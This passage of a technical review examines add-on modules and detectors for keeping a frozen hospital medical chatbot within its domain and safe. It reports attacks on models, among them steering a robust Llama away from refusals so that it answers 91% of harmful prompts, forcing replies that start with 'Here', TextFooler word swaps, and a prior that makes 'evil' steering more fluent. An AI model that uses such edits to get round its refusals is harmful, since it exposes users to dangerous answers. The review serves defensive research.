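Medical states also have a different distribution after each block, so each module has a different target. And each new word of the assistant's reply enters the first block uncorrected. The single-pass factor therefore does not predict the effect of a chain of modules, which has to be measured in the running model.

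### The Generative Latent Prior

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) reports the most thorough test of restoring a language model's hidden states. Its Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It learns the whole distribution of hidden states and can generate new ones from pure noise.

The team ran 1 billion tokens of web text through frozen Llama models and collected the hidden states from a middle layer. For each state $z_0$ they drew noise $\varepsilon$ and a mixing level $t$ between 0 and 1, and formed

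$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon.$$

The network learned to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the clean state to the noise, from $z_t$ and $t$. To correct an edited state, they mixed it equally with noise ($t = 0.5$) and followed the predicted direction backwards in about 20 small steps. More noise allows a bigger correction but preserves less of the original state. If states had the one-dimensional distribution above, this setting would move a state from 10 to about 7 on average. In-domain states would keep their spread, but half of their variance would come from the added noise.

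The first question for an add-on is how much its correction disturbs ordinary text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares the GLP with a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of learned features. Lower values are better in every row. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and covariances of two sets of states. The GLP generated its set from pure noise, while the autoencoder had the easier task of rebuilding real states.

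| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | GLP |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance to real states (2.60 at best) | 6.91 | 5.93 |
| Rise in next-token loss, base model | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Rise in next-token loss, instruction-tuned model | 0.222 | 0.086 |

The rise in loss was small, given that the team replaced the states of nearly all tokens at that layer. It was larger for the instruction-tuned model because the GLP was trained on the base model's states, so the hospital would have to train a GLP on its own chat model's states. Generated states looked almost identical to real ones in a two-dimensional plot, but their Fréchet distance was more than twice the best achievable value, so the GLP had not learned the distribution perfectly.

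It is also very large. The version for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3.4 billion weights, about 200 times as many as the hospital's 32 bottleneck modules together. Running it 20 times for each token takes roughly eight times as much arithmetic as running the language model. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the team tried GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion weights. Each 60-fold increase in training compute there halved the gap between the loss and its estimated floor, and steering results improved as the loss fell.

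The team found that the network had to be wide relative to the hidden state, which is a problem for bottleneck modules. A module with a bottleneck of 64 can use only 64 directions, so if noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the module can remove at most 1.6% of the noise's squared length.

### What the correction preserves

Luo, Feng and colleagues designed the GLP to repair the side effects of steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. A long vector has a strong effect but often makes the output ungrammatical or repetitive. With the GLP correction, the output was more fluent for the same strength of effect. This held when steering for positive sentiment, 500 features of a sparse autoencoder, and three personality traits.

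One of the traits was "evil". The steering vector alone scored 34 out of 100 for fluency at a strength of 2, and the vector with the GLP scored the same at a strength of 3. At equal fluency, the corrected model therefore expressed the trait more strongly. In one example, when asked about punishing criminals, the uncorrected model rambled, and the corrected one wrote more coherently about delighting in people's suffering. A density model makes a state more typical of its training text without making it safer, and can help a harmful edit work.

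The GLP's purpose is almost the opposite of the safety map's, since it is meant to preserve a state's meaning, while the map should change the meaning of an off-domain state. Engineers could train it only on medical states and use more noise, but Luo, Feng and colleagues trained it on general web text and did not test whether it could change a state's subject. Their model also treats each token separately, so every token of a tax question could get a plausible medical state while the sequence as a whole makes no sense. *UniSteer* (2026) adds a text condition to the same kind of training, which might let engineers describe the states they want.

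Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, trained a generative latent prior on the hidden states of ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. They steered ESM-2 towards proteins with a different charge, stability or attraction to water. Correcting an isolated steered state once made it typical again and increased the change in the property.

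Hinjos and Urcelay then rewrote whole proteins over 30 rounds, replacing a tenth of the positions and applying the correction in each round. When they fed the finished proteins back into the model, the hidden states were no more typical than those of proteins made without the correction. They blame the rewriting and the conversion of states into discrete symbols. This result is a reason to check typicality in the finished answer as well as straight after each module, although it doesn't show that an add-on would fail in the same way, because a round of rewriting does much more than one frozen block.

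### Denoisers tested on changed words

The GLP experiments started from hidden states that researchers had edited directly. Other studies have tried to restore the hidden states that models produce from altered text, using models that classify or represent sentences.

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early example, freezes a BERT classifier already trained to withstand attacks and places a small diffusion network between BERT's final layer and the classification layer. The diffusion network learns to predict noise added to the hidden states of clean text. At inference, the system makes ten noisy copies of each hidden state, denoises them in five steps, and averages the results.

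The team tested it with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. The table shows how often versions of the system still assigned news articles to the right topic.

| System | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned BERT | 10.2% |
| BERT trained to withstand attacks | 54.7% |
| DiffuseDef without denoising | 57.1% |
| DiffuseDef without averaging | 64.2% |
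| DiffuseDef without attack training | 80.3% |
| Full DiffuseDef | 84.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered articles barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.8%. Denoising a single copy gained about ten points, and averaging ten noisy copies without denoising gained two, so most of the improvement came from combining the two. The denoiser reduced the distance between the hidden states of the original and altered texts by only 15%, from 12.5 to 10.7. The random noise itself probably provides some of the protection by making it harder for an attacker to find the words that matter. Successful TextFooler attacks needed about twice as many queries as before.

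Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, used a loss closer to the one a safety add-on would need. They froze BERT, averaged its final hidden states to get one vector per sentence, and did the same for a copy of the sentence in which they had deleted, masked or replaced 70% of the content words. A small network compressed each vector to 128 numbers and expanded it again. With $z$ for the clean vector, $\hat z_{\text{clean}}$ for its reconstruction and $\hat z_{\text{alt}}$ for the reconstruction from the altered sentence, they minimised

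$$L = L_{\text{contrast}} + \frac{1}{d}\|\hat z_{\text{alt}} - z\|^2 + \frac{1}{d}\|\hat z_{\text{clean}} - z\|^2.$$

The contrastive term pulls together the compressed vectors of a sentence and its altered copy and pushes them away from those of other sentences. The second term trains the network to repair damaged vectors, and the third trains it to leave clean ones unchanged.

In the test, the new network had to pick the original of an altered sentence from 3,000 candidates. With 90% of the content words masked, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 16% for SimCSE, the best of three other sentence encoders. With synonyms instead of masks, its lead was only 90% to 84%. The comparison favours the new network because it was trained on exactly these alterations. The test also used the 128 compressed numbers rather than the reconstructed vectors, so it doesn't show whether a frozen model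 could continue from a repaired state. Heydari and colleagues didn't measure any downstream task or test what each term of the loss contributes.

Both studies start with a sentence and alter it. TextFooler changes a few words and tries to keep the meaning. The heaviest alterations in *CDAE* destroy most of the sentence, but the correct result is still the original. Neither result is evidence that a denoiser can handle a change of subject.

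None of the denoising experiments measured refusals either, and a denoiser trained on medical text might weaken them. Textbooks and leaflets contain almost no refusals, so the denoiser could treat the model's hidden state as damage when the model is about to refuse the prescription question. In the one-dimensional example, if that state lies at 3 and the model refuses only above 2, two passes move it to 1.9 and the model answers. A denoiser cannot mark a region as unsafe, unlike BarrierSteer, which steers hidden states with learned safety constraints.

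### States that no prompt produces

Matching and denoising both aim for hidden states like those the model produces when it reads medical text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely fails to reach such states exactly, instead producing hidden states that no prompt can produce in the unmodified model.

The proof uses a counting argument. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt gives one hidden state at each token and block, so the natural states are isolated points in a continuous space, and every other point in that space is a hole.

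To show that steering lands in a hole, Mishra and colleagues take two prompts and consider the squared distance

$$g(\Theta, v) = \big\|\,r' - (\tilde r + v)\,\big\|^2,$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights, $v$ for the steering vector, $r'$ for the natural state of one prompt and $\tilde r$ for the state of the other before the vector is added. For common smooth nonlinearities, $g$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Since $g$ is not zero everywhere, random weights and a random vector have zero probability of producing an exact match. Adding up finitely many zero probabilities still gives zero.

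Two further theorems cover more realistic cases. One covers steering vectors computed in the usual way, as the difference between two average hidden states. The other shows that if a vector is deliberately chosen to match a natural state at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the argument from random initial weights to trained ones.

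The team also searched for matching prompts on three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompt from natural hidden states, but for steered states it found no match even for the first token. When the team chose the nearest token at each position instead, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model gave its normal, unsteered response to it.

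The theorems concern a fixed vector added at every token, so they don't strictly apply to a trained module with a ReLU, which may also leave some states unchanged. But under the counting argument, there is no reason to expect a state that the module does change to match a natural one exactly. Engineers can at most hope to get close, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones. The theorems also don't account for rounding in computer arithmetic, although a test on a 4-bit version of a model gave the same result.

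A correction that misses the natural states is not necessarily harmful. Noise-and-denoise corrections probably miss them too, yet the GLP raised the next-token loss by only 0.05 to 0.09. The language model seems to handle states close to familiar ones reasonably well when it predicts ordinary text.

The original model's safety test results don't cover the states that the add-on creates, because no prompt can put the original model into them. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand disturbances of its hidden states. It gave no harmful answers to 572 harmful prompts when they forced its reply to begin with "Here", but it answered 91% of the time when they steered it away from refusing. They scored the answers by keyword matching and chose the steering vector to do damage, so an add-on should do much better. Still, a model that reliably refuses harmful prompts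 may stop doing so when its hidden states are edited.

In the nearest-token result, steered states stayed closer to their original prompt than to any alternative the search considered. This raises a further doubt about the map, because a mapped tax question might likewise remain closer to the original tax question than to any medical one.

### Training a whole add-on

The following procedure is a synthesis of parts that researchers have tested separately. Nobody has shown that the combination works. For each module $f_\ell$, placed after block $\ell$, the combined loss is

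$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \sum_\ell \Big( a\,\mathbb{E}\|f_\ell(h_\ell+\sigma\varepsilon)-h_\ell\|^2 + b\,\mathbb{E}\|f_\ell(h_\ell)-h_\ell\|^2 \Big).$$

The training loss combines next-token prediction on domain and policy text, denoising, and an identity term that penalises any change to clean in-domain states. Engineers who also have off-domain text can add a matching loss.

The identity term protects the metformin question at the cost of a weaker correction. If a module can only multiply its input by a constant, the best constant in the one-dimensional example is

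$$k = \frac{(a+b)\lambda}{(a+b)\lambda + a\sigma^2}.$$

With $b=0$ this is 0.8, as before. With equal weights it is 0.89, and the state at 10 takes 14 passes instead of 8. A nonlinear module can treat near and distant states differently, but only if its training includes distant ones.

1. **Prepare the text.** Divide the domain and policy corpora into training, tuning and test documents. Include ordinary medical questions with the frozen model's own answers, since textbooks alone don't resemble the conversations that the assistant will have.

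2. **Cache the hidden states.** Run the training text through the frozen model and save the states after each chosen block, along with their averages and standard deviations for rescaling. At two bytes per number, 10 million tokens and 16 blocks of width 4,096 take up about 1.3 terabytes. The GLP team avoided storing everything by filling a fixed-size buffer and emptying it as training proceeded.

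3. **Attach the modules.** Start with the upper blocks, where the UDApter experiments found the largest differences between domains. Set the output matrices to zero. Use wide modules, or restrict the noise to directions that a narrow module can correct.

4. **Create the corrupted copies.** Add noise at several levels. Also alter some of the text itself, as in *CDAE*, and cache the resulting states, because changed words damage a hidden state in a more realistic way than random noise does.

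5. **Train block by block.** Train the lowest module on its denoising and identity terms, freeze it, recompute the states that reach the next module, and continue upwards. This needs no gradients through the frozen blocks. The recomputation matters because the original cache contains states from a model with no modules, and each module should learn from the inputs it will actually receive. The clean targets still come from the original cache.

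6. **Train jointly for a short time.** Switch all the modules on and minimise the full loss, with gradients passing through the frozen blocks. The modules can then adjust to each other and to the blocks between them. This takes much more memory. It may also undo some of the denoising if the next-token term has too much weight.

7. **Choose the settings on in-domain text.** Select the noise levels, the weights $a$ and $b$, and the strength of the correction using the tuning documents. One possible rule is to take the strongest correction that keeps the rise in next-token loss below a fixed limit. This needs no harmful prompts, but it measures only how well the add-on preserves normal behaviour.

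8. **Test the complete system.** Compare answers and refusals with the modules on and off, for in-domain and off-domain requests, and check the hidden states again after the model has written its reply. Measuring refusals requires harmful prompts that nobody used in training or tuning. The hospital would have to borrow a public set such as HarmBench and add medical cases like the prescription question.

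## Whether to remap, flag or refuse an off-domain request

Before the hospital can test its add-on, it has to decide how the assistant should handle the tax question. The training objectives don't determine whether the user should get an answer, a refusal or something else.

### Domain and harm are separate questions

A request can be medical or not, and harmful or not, which gives four combinations. The bottom-right request is new.

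| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **In-domain** | "What are the common side effects of metformin?" | "How can I alter a prescription so that the pharmacist gives me more oxycodone?" |
| **Off-domain** | "Can I deduct my home office from my income tax?" | "How can I fake receipts to get a bigger tax refund?" |

A domain map separates the rows of this table but not the columns. Even a perfect map leaves the prescription question to the frozen model. The map changes both tax requests, so it may distort the harmless home-office question. The fake-receipts request is the only one that is off-domain and also gives good reason to intervene.

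*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) includes a benchmark of 1,100 harmful medical requests in ten categories, all medically coherent, so that simple keyword filters miss them. About 40% use a professional pretext, such as writing a toxicology report. This makes them look more like the hospital's own documents, so a domain map is even less likely to move them. The benchmark also has 1,000 harmless medical exam questions, which would expose a filter that simply blocks all medical questions.

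The hospital may also have reasons to restrict harmless off-domain answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats advice outside a product's declared purpose as a risk even when the advice is correct, because it can breach regulations or professional norms. This justifies declining the tax question or sending the user elsewhere, but not answering a different question.

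### Three ways to handle the tax question

With remapping, the model generates its reply from the shifted hidden states. If the shift is small, the assistant may still answer a user's tax question as before. If it is large, the assistant might instead explain how to claim home medical equipment on health insurance. That reply could be fluent and even correct, but it would answer a different question from the one the user asked, and nothing in the system would record the change.

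Anthropic's 2024 public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some idea of how this might look. The company strengthened one internal feature of a Claude model, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, without changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model. When the software developer Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with a fluent justification (*Golden Gate Claude*). The demonstration applied one fixed change to every input, so it didn't test a domain map. A bridge in an answer about pelicans is also much easier to notice than a slide from tax deductions to insurance claims would be.

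Flagging leaves the hidden states unchanged. A detector scores the request, and another part of the system may then answer normally but log the request, send it to a different model, or refuse. The *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), which supports scientists who submit protein structures to a public database, uses a language model to classify each message before searching the documentation. It declines sales pitches and job applications. If it accepts a question that the documentation doesn't cover, it says so and points the user to other resources or to staff.

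A user whose request is refused knows what happened. A medical assistant asked about taxes, for example, might reply that it handles only medical questions and suggest the tax authority's website. Users can also notice mistaken refusals, so a patient who gets this reply to a medical question can rephrase the question or complain.

The simplest way to get refusals is to describe the assistant's purpose in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 assistants, including one for medical scheduling. Llama-3.1-8B, the same size as the hospital's model, accepted 99.5% of the questions within its purpose but refused only 25.5% of the off-topic ones. Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters refused 99.3% of off-topic questions. Mistral 24B refused 99.9%, but also turned away 27% of the legitimate questions.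 Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each question raised Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate for off-topic questions from 69.7% to 98.4% and lowered its acceptance of legitimate ones by only 1.3 points.

Lei and colleagues also tried changing hidden states. They ran 15 in-domain questions under the normal system prompt and under an inverted one, which told the model to reject its own subject and accept everything else. They then computed a steering vector from the differences between the two sets of hidden states. For the medical scheduler, steering raised off-topic refusals from 78% to 88% in Qwen3-4B, with no drop in acceptance of legitimate questions. In Ministral 8B it raised refusals from 86% to 100%, but acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 77% to 65%. These results may be somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer and strength found in a search. Still, they suggest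 that the hospital's modules could map an off-domain state towards refusal instead of towards medicine.

### IBM's comparison of ways to limit a model

The broadest comparison of methods comes from IBM Research. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B, Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all instruction-tuned, to perform some kinds of task and reject all others. The tasks included sentiment analysis, summarisation, story writing and working out the result of a described program. These are types of work rather than subjects like medicine. Each training run usually had 2,048 prompts to accept and 2,048 to reject. The main methods were:

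- **System prompting** names the accepted tasks and tells the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The other methods used the same prompt.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a LoRA adapter to give correct answers to accepted prompts and the fixed refusal to rejected ones.
- **Preference learning**, here direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains an adapter on pairs of replies, so that the right one becomes more probable relative to the wrong one.
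- **A probe** is a small classifier that reads the frozen model's hidden states, averaged over the prompt at every layer, and decides whether to accept.
- **Circuit Breakers** trains an adapter to disrupt the hidden states of rejected prompts.

Circuit Breakers is the closest of these to a domain map. Write $r(x)$ for the original hidden states at the chosen layers and $r'(x)$ for those with the adapter on. For an accepted prompt $x_a$ and a rejected one $x_r$, the loss is

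$$L = \alpha(t)\,\|r(x_a) - r'(x_a)\|^2 + \beta(t)\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_r), r'(x_r))\big),$$

where $\alpha(t)$ and $\beta(t)$ change over the course of training. The first term keeps accepted states in place, like the identity term in the proposed add-on. The second turns rejected states until they are at right angles to their original direction. It specifies no destination, and the reply often collapses into the same token repeated over and over. Yunis and colleagues count such output as a rejection, so a high rejection rate for Circuit Breakers doesn't mean that users got a polite refusal.

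The table gives results for Mistral in two experiments. In the first, the model had to accept six kinds of language task and learned to reject mathematics and program execution. The second swapped the two groups of tasks. "Unseen" refers to question answering and general requests, which the model should have rejected but which appeared in neither training set.

| Method | Language: wrongly rejected | Language: unseen rejected | Maths and programs: wrongly rejected | Maths and programs: unseen rejected |
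|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every trained method rejected at least 95% of the kinds of task it had learned to reject, so the methods differed mostly on kinds they had not seen in training. In the first experiment, fine-tuning did worse on those unseen kinds than the system prompt alone. But it raised the average score on accepted tasks from 0.25 to 0.46, while Circuit Breakers did not change that score.

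### Why variety mattered more than quantity

Supervised fine-tuning improved greatly when the rejected examples were more varied. In further experiments, Yunis and colleagues increased the number of rejected task types while keeping the total at 2,048 prompts, so the improvement came from variety rather than extra data. With sentiment analysis as the accepted task, Circuit Breakers did relatively better when there were few types, and fine-tuning was much stronger when there were many.

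This is probably because a narrow set of examples allows a shortcut. A model trained to reject only requests for summaries can lower its loss by learning to recognise those requests, and it will then still answer a request for a recipe. Once the rejected examples also include stories, dialogues and programs, the simplest rule that fits them all is to refuse anything except sentiment analysis.

Circuit Breakers struggled with larger and more varied sets. Yunis and colleagues suggest this is because variety makes the optimisation harder, since one adapter has to turn many different hidden states away from their original directions at once. They also found that fine-tuning and DPO changed hidden states mainly near the end of the prompt, whereas Circuit Breakers changed them throughout.

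The pattern has exceptions. When the model had to accept only one kind of summary, Circuit Breakers did very poorly on unseen tasks, even though its training set was narrow. It was also sensitive to small changes in the number of training steps. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe when varied examples are available.

The hospital should therefore collect off-domain text from many subjects, whichever design it chooses. A hundred questions each about tax, cooking, travel and other subjects would be more useful than a thousand about tax alone. The probe looks attractive because it leaves the frozen model unchanged and needs only topic labels, but it wrongly rejected 19% of legitimate requests in one experiment. No method in the study tried to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

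### Learning what belongs

No collection of off-domain text covers everything, so some researchers train a detector on in-domain text alone. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, did this with frozen Gemma-2 models. They used sparse autoencoders to find the ten strongest features of a text at each layer, then counted how often each feature followed another from one layer to the next. A text with unusual transitions gets a high off-domain score.

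With newsgroup posts as the domain, the 2-billion-parameter model distinguished them from very different texts, such as film reviews, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Even so, at the threshold that caught 95% of the reviews in one collection, the detector also wrongly flagged 62% of the newsgroup posts. On CLINC150, which covers 150 narrow kinds of user request, AUROC fell to 0.74.

Most of the detectors' mistakes were understandable. A detector trained on business news accepted technology stories about company earnings, and one trained on technology news accepted business stories about software launches. The hospital can likewise expect its detector to accept a question about deducting medical expenses.

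Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply the idea to safety. Their system, T3, learns from about 40,000 acceptable prompts and treats anything sufficiently unusual as a potential threat. It uses three text encoders rather than the hidden states of the model it protects. T3 compares a new prompt with the acceptable ones in each encoder's space, for example by checking whether it is as close to one of them as that prompt's own nearest neighbours are. Four measurements from each encoder give 12 numbers, and a one-class classifier learns which combinations are normal.

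This approach avoids relying on a list of harms, which is always incomplete. The defender has to keep extending such a list because an attacker needs only one kind of request that it omits. Describing acceptable use requires no harmful examples, and 500 acceptable prompts were enough for good results on most of the benchmarks.

The table shows T3's results with one of its two classifiers. The false alarm rate is the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful text. The last column gives the lowest false alarm rate among the other systems compared.

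| Source of harmful text | AUROC | T3 false alarms | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2% | 52% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.97 | 17% | 14% |
| POLY-GUARD, human resources | 1.00 | 0.4% | 74% |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17% | 67% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% | 36% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 88% | 73% |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 88% | 74% |

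T3 far outperformed every rival on offensive posts and workplace violations. Ganguly and colleagues describe its OffensEval result as 37 times better than the best baseline, but their comparison is with DuoGuard, a guard model. Perspective, an established moderation service, had fewer false alarms than DuoGuard, and compared with Perspective the factor is about 26. On XSTest, T3 did little better than chance.

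Even the good results are hard to interpret, because the harmful prompts came from each benchmark and the safe ones from general instruction datasets. A detector could score well by detecting that a prompt concerns human resources, whether or not it breaks a rule. Testing T3 on POLY-GUARD's pairs of safe and unsafe examples would show whether it detects violations or only the topic. Two of the four measurements also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so the scores might change when a few harmful requests arrive among many ordinary ones.

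Ganguly and colleagues also probed T3's limits by training it on the preferred replies in a public preference dataset and testing whether it could detect the rejected ones, which often differed by only a few words. Neither T3 nor the other methods did better than chance. But when harmful requests were rewritten as a student's questions, T3 detected 95% of them while wrongly flagging only 4.4% of safe prompts. They conclude that the approach works only when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions.

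The hospital's main problem is that harmful requests can look more typical than harmless ones. A patient's question about a rare disease may be unusual but harmless. The prescription question uses the everyday vocabulary of a pharmacy manual, and it may look entirely typical if the corpus includes a guideline on forged prescriptions.

### What labelled examples add

A detector that learns from harmful examples can separate requests within a single subject. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, use the hidden states of a frozen model and prompts labelled safe or harmful. At each layer they take the hidden state of the prompt's last token and compute two averages, or prototypes, one for each label. They then measure how far a new prompt's state $h$ is from each prototype $\mu_c$:

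$$d(h,\mu_c) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how hidden states normally vary, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The final score is a weighted combination of the most informative layers.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's average F1 score over eight benchmarks was 88.3, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the best separate guard model in the study. On XSTest, where T3 was close to chance, the detector's F1 score was 97.4, although the two studies used different measures and different safe prompts. The detector flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts. It needed only about 1,000 labelled examples to be competitive and added almost no computation, since the model calculates the hidden states anyway.

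These results show that a frozen model's hidden states contain information about harm that a domain map does not use. Some of this information probably comes from the model's own safety training, because the same method scored only 78.3 on the untuned version of Llama.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compared two ways of handling a flagged prompt. One replaced the answer with a standard refusal. The other steered the hidden states with a vector computed from 5,000 harmful and 5,000 safe responses. The table gives the attack success rate and, in brackets, the share of harmless prompts refused.

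| Model | No intervention | Refuse if flagged | Steer if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.2% (2.5%) | 15.5% (5.9%) | 44.6% (4.7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% (1.9%) | 15.9% (6.2%) | 45.9% (3.6%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.8% (5.9%) | 14.6% (6.0%) | 19.4% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% (2.2%) | 18.3% (6.2%) | 48.7% (2.5%) |

The plain refusal prevented more harmful answers than steering in all four models, but it also led to a few more refusals of harmless prompts in three of them. For Llama, steering was worse than doing nothing. The test prompts came from the same collection as the detector's training prompts, which favours both responses equally. The steering vector was also much cruder than a trained map. But the comparison is still close to the hospital's choice, because the detector was the same and only the response differed.

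### The case for and against remapping

Remapping is attractive mainly because the size of the correction can vary. A flag needs a threshold, so two nearly identical questions can get opposite treatment, and a medical question just past the threshold gets no answer. A map could make a small correction to a borderline question and a large one to a question about tax. If the map is slightly wrong about a medical question, the patient may still get a good answer.

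However, small changes in hidden states don't guarantee small changes in the reply. A map can create its own threshold at a point nobody chose, like the denoiser in the earlier two-state example.

Neither a map nor a detector trained only on acceptable or in-domain text requires anyone to foresee each harm, and the detector doesn't change the request. Not having to foresee each harm is a reason to learn what is normal, but not a reason to remap a request rather than flag it.

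The main objection to remapping is that it can change a request's meaning without anyone knowing. The user may then act on a confident answer to a slightly different question, whereas a refusal would let them look elsewhere. The map may also erase information that the frozen model needs to refuse, a known risk of matching. A system that is allowed to decline can discard outputs to which a guide model assigns too low a probability, which makes it easier to prove limits on what the system will produce.

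On present evidence, flagging a request and then openly refusing it is the better default for the hospital. The hospital should use separate detectors for subject and harm, since neither can replace the other. The harm detector needs labelled prompts, but a public collection might be enough to start with.

A fair test could overturn this conclusion. The hospital could train a map and a probe on the same medical and off-domain text, then adjust both until they did the same small amount of damage to answers like the metformin one. It would then compare them on all four kinds of request, counting correct answers, refusals, harmful answers and garbled text separately. The benchmark of harmful medical queries would cover the top-right cell of the table, where neither method has an obvious advantage.

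The test also needs to count replies that answer a different question. *Refusal Steering* (2025) has a label for replies that sharply narrow a question or redirect it to a safer, loosely related topic. In one example, a question about how authoritarian governments suppress dissent gets a reply about ancient Rome. A stricter check would show a judge only the reply and ask which of several questions it answers. If judges often chose a medical question when the user had asked about tax, the map would be changing the meaning of requests, even if the replies looked safe. Remapping would be worth its extra risk only if it rarely did this and produced fewer harmful answers than the probe with a standard refusal.

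## Results from safety add-ons tested on frozen models

No published study appears to have attached modules to the blocks of a frozen model, trained them on unlabelled domain text and then measured harmful answers. *A Better Start for Language Models* (2026) uses a fairly similar training method. It keeps every weight frozen and learns a few vectors, which the model adds at the first positions of a text. Attention carries their influence to every later token. The training loss is next-token prediction on documents from one domain plus a small penalty on the size of the vectors, so nothing in it concerns refusals.

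Several safety add-ons have greatly changed the behaviour of frozen models. All of them learned from harmful prompts, refusals or preferred answers that people or other models had labelled.

### Five systems trained with labels

Two of the systems use a side network that reads the frozen model's hidden states. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses one such network to score requests and another to adjust next-token probabilities. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) uses its side network only to decide whether to refuse. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's weights, generates this side network from the model's average hidden states on 50 ordinary prompts, so it doesn't have to be trained afresh for each fine-tuned model.

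Two other add-ons change the model's input. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) places the same 50 trained vectors, called a safety policy patch, in front of every prompt. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a small transformer that rewrites the system prompt's vectors to suit each request.

Only *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) puts a module between the model's blocks, as the proposed add-on would. Halfway up the model, the module compresses the hidden states into a short binary code. One bit of the code indicates whether the request is safe, and the upper blocks learn to answer when that bit is 1 and refuse when it is 0.

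The table gives the main results. StrongREJECT scores how fully a model helps with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10, and GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

| System | Base model | Labels needed | Safety result | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled Safety Adapters | Zephyr-7B | Pairs of better and worse answers; prompts marked safe or unsafe | StrongREJECT 0.58 → 0.04 | MT-Bench 7.07 → 6.89 |
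| HyperSafe | Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B | Harmful prompts, with ordinary task prompts as safe ones | Harmful answers 19–31% → 0.1% or less on average | Task accuracy 69.3% → 68.5% (Llama), 73.0% → 72.8% (Qwen) |
| Safety policy patches | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | A safer model's refusals; answer pairs filtered by a classifier | HarmBench attack success 68–70% → 0% | Not measured on harmless requests |
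| Sysformer | Five chat models of up to 8 billion parameters | Prompts marked harmful or safe | Refusals of harmful prompts 10–100% → 90–100% | Refusals of safe prompts 3–70% → 3–20% |
| Safe Transformer | Llama-3.2-1B | Prompts marked safe or unsafe; an answer and a refusal for each prompt | Attack success 24.1% → 2.2% | GSM8K 36.1% → 24.0% |

### Which base models really stay frozen

The first four systems leave all of the base model's weights unchanged during safety training, but in two of them the researchers had already altered the model. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an ordinary task, which weakened its refusals, and then froze it. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on harmless instructions to make them more compliant, so their patch repairs damage they had caused deliberately.

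Safe Transformer is a borderline case of a frozen-model add-on. Feng and colleagues freeze the whole model while they train the classifier that sets the safety bit. They then add LoRA to the upper half of the blocks so that those blocks learn to respond to the bit. While attached, the LoRA adapter changes what the upper blocks compute on every request, including harmless ones.

The arithmetic score fell by a third even with the bit set to "safe". Knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell less, from 46.2% to 41.7%. Feng and colleagues point out that their training data contained no mathematics and that the narrow code may discard steps of reasoning. Results from a single model with 1 billion parameters aren't enough to show whether modules between blocks generally do this much harm. Still, the system placed most like the hospital's add-on also lost the most ordinary ability.

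### Detecting harm takes very little

Krishna and colleagues compared detectors of different sizes on four frozen chat models. The table shows AUC for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column covers a different kind of task, finding factual errors in summaries.

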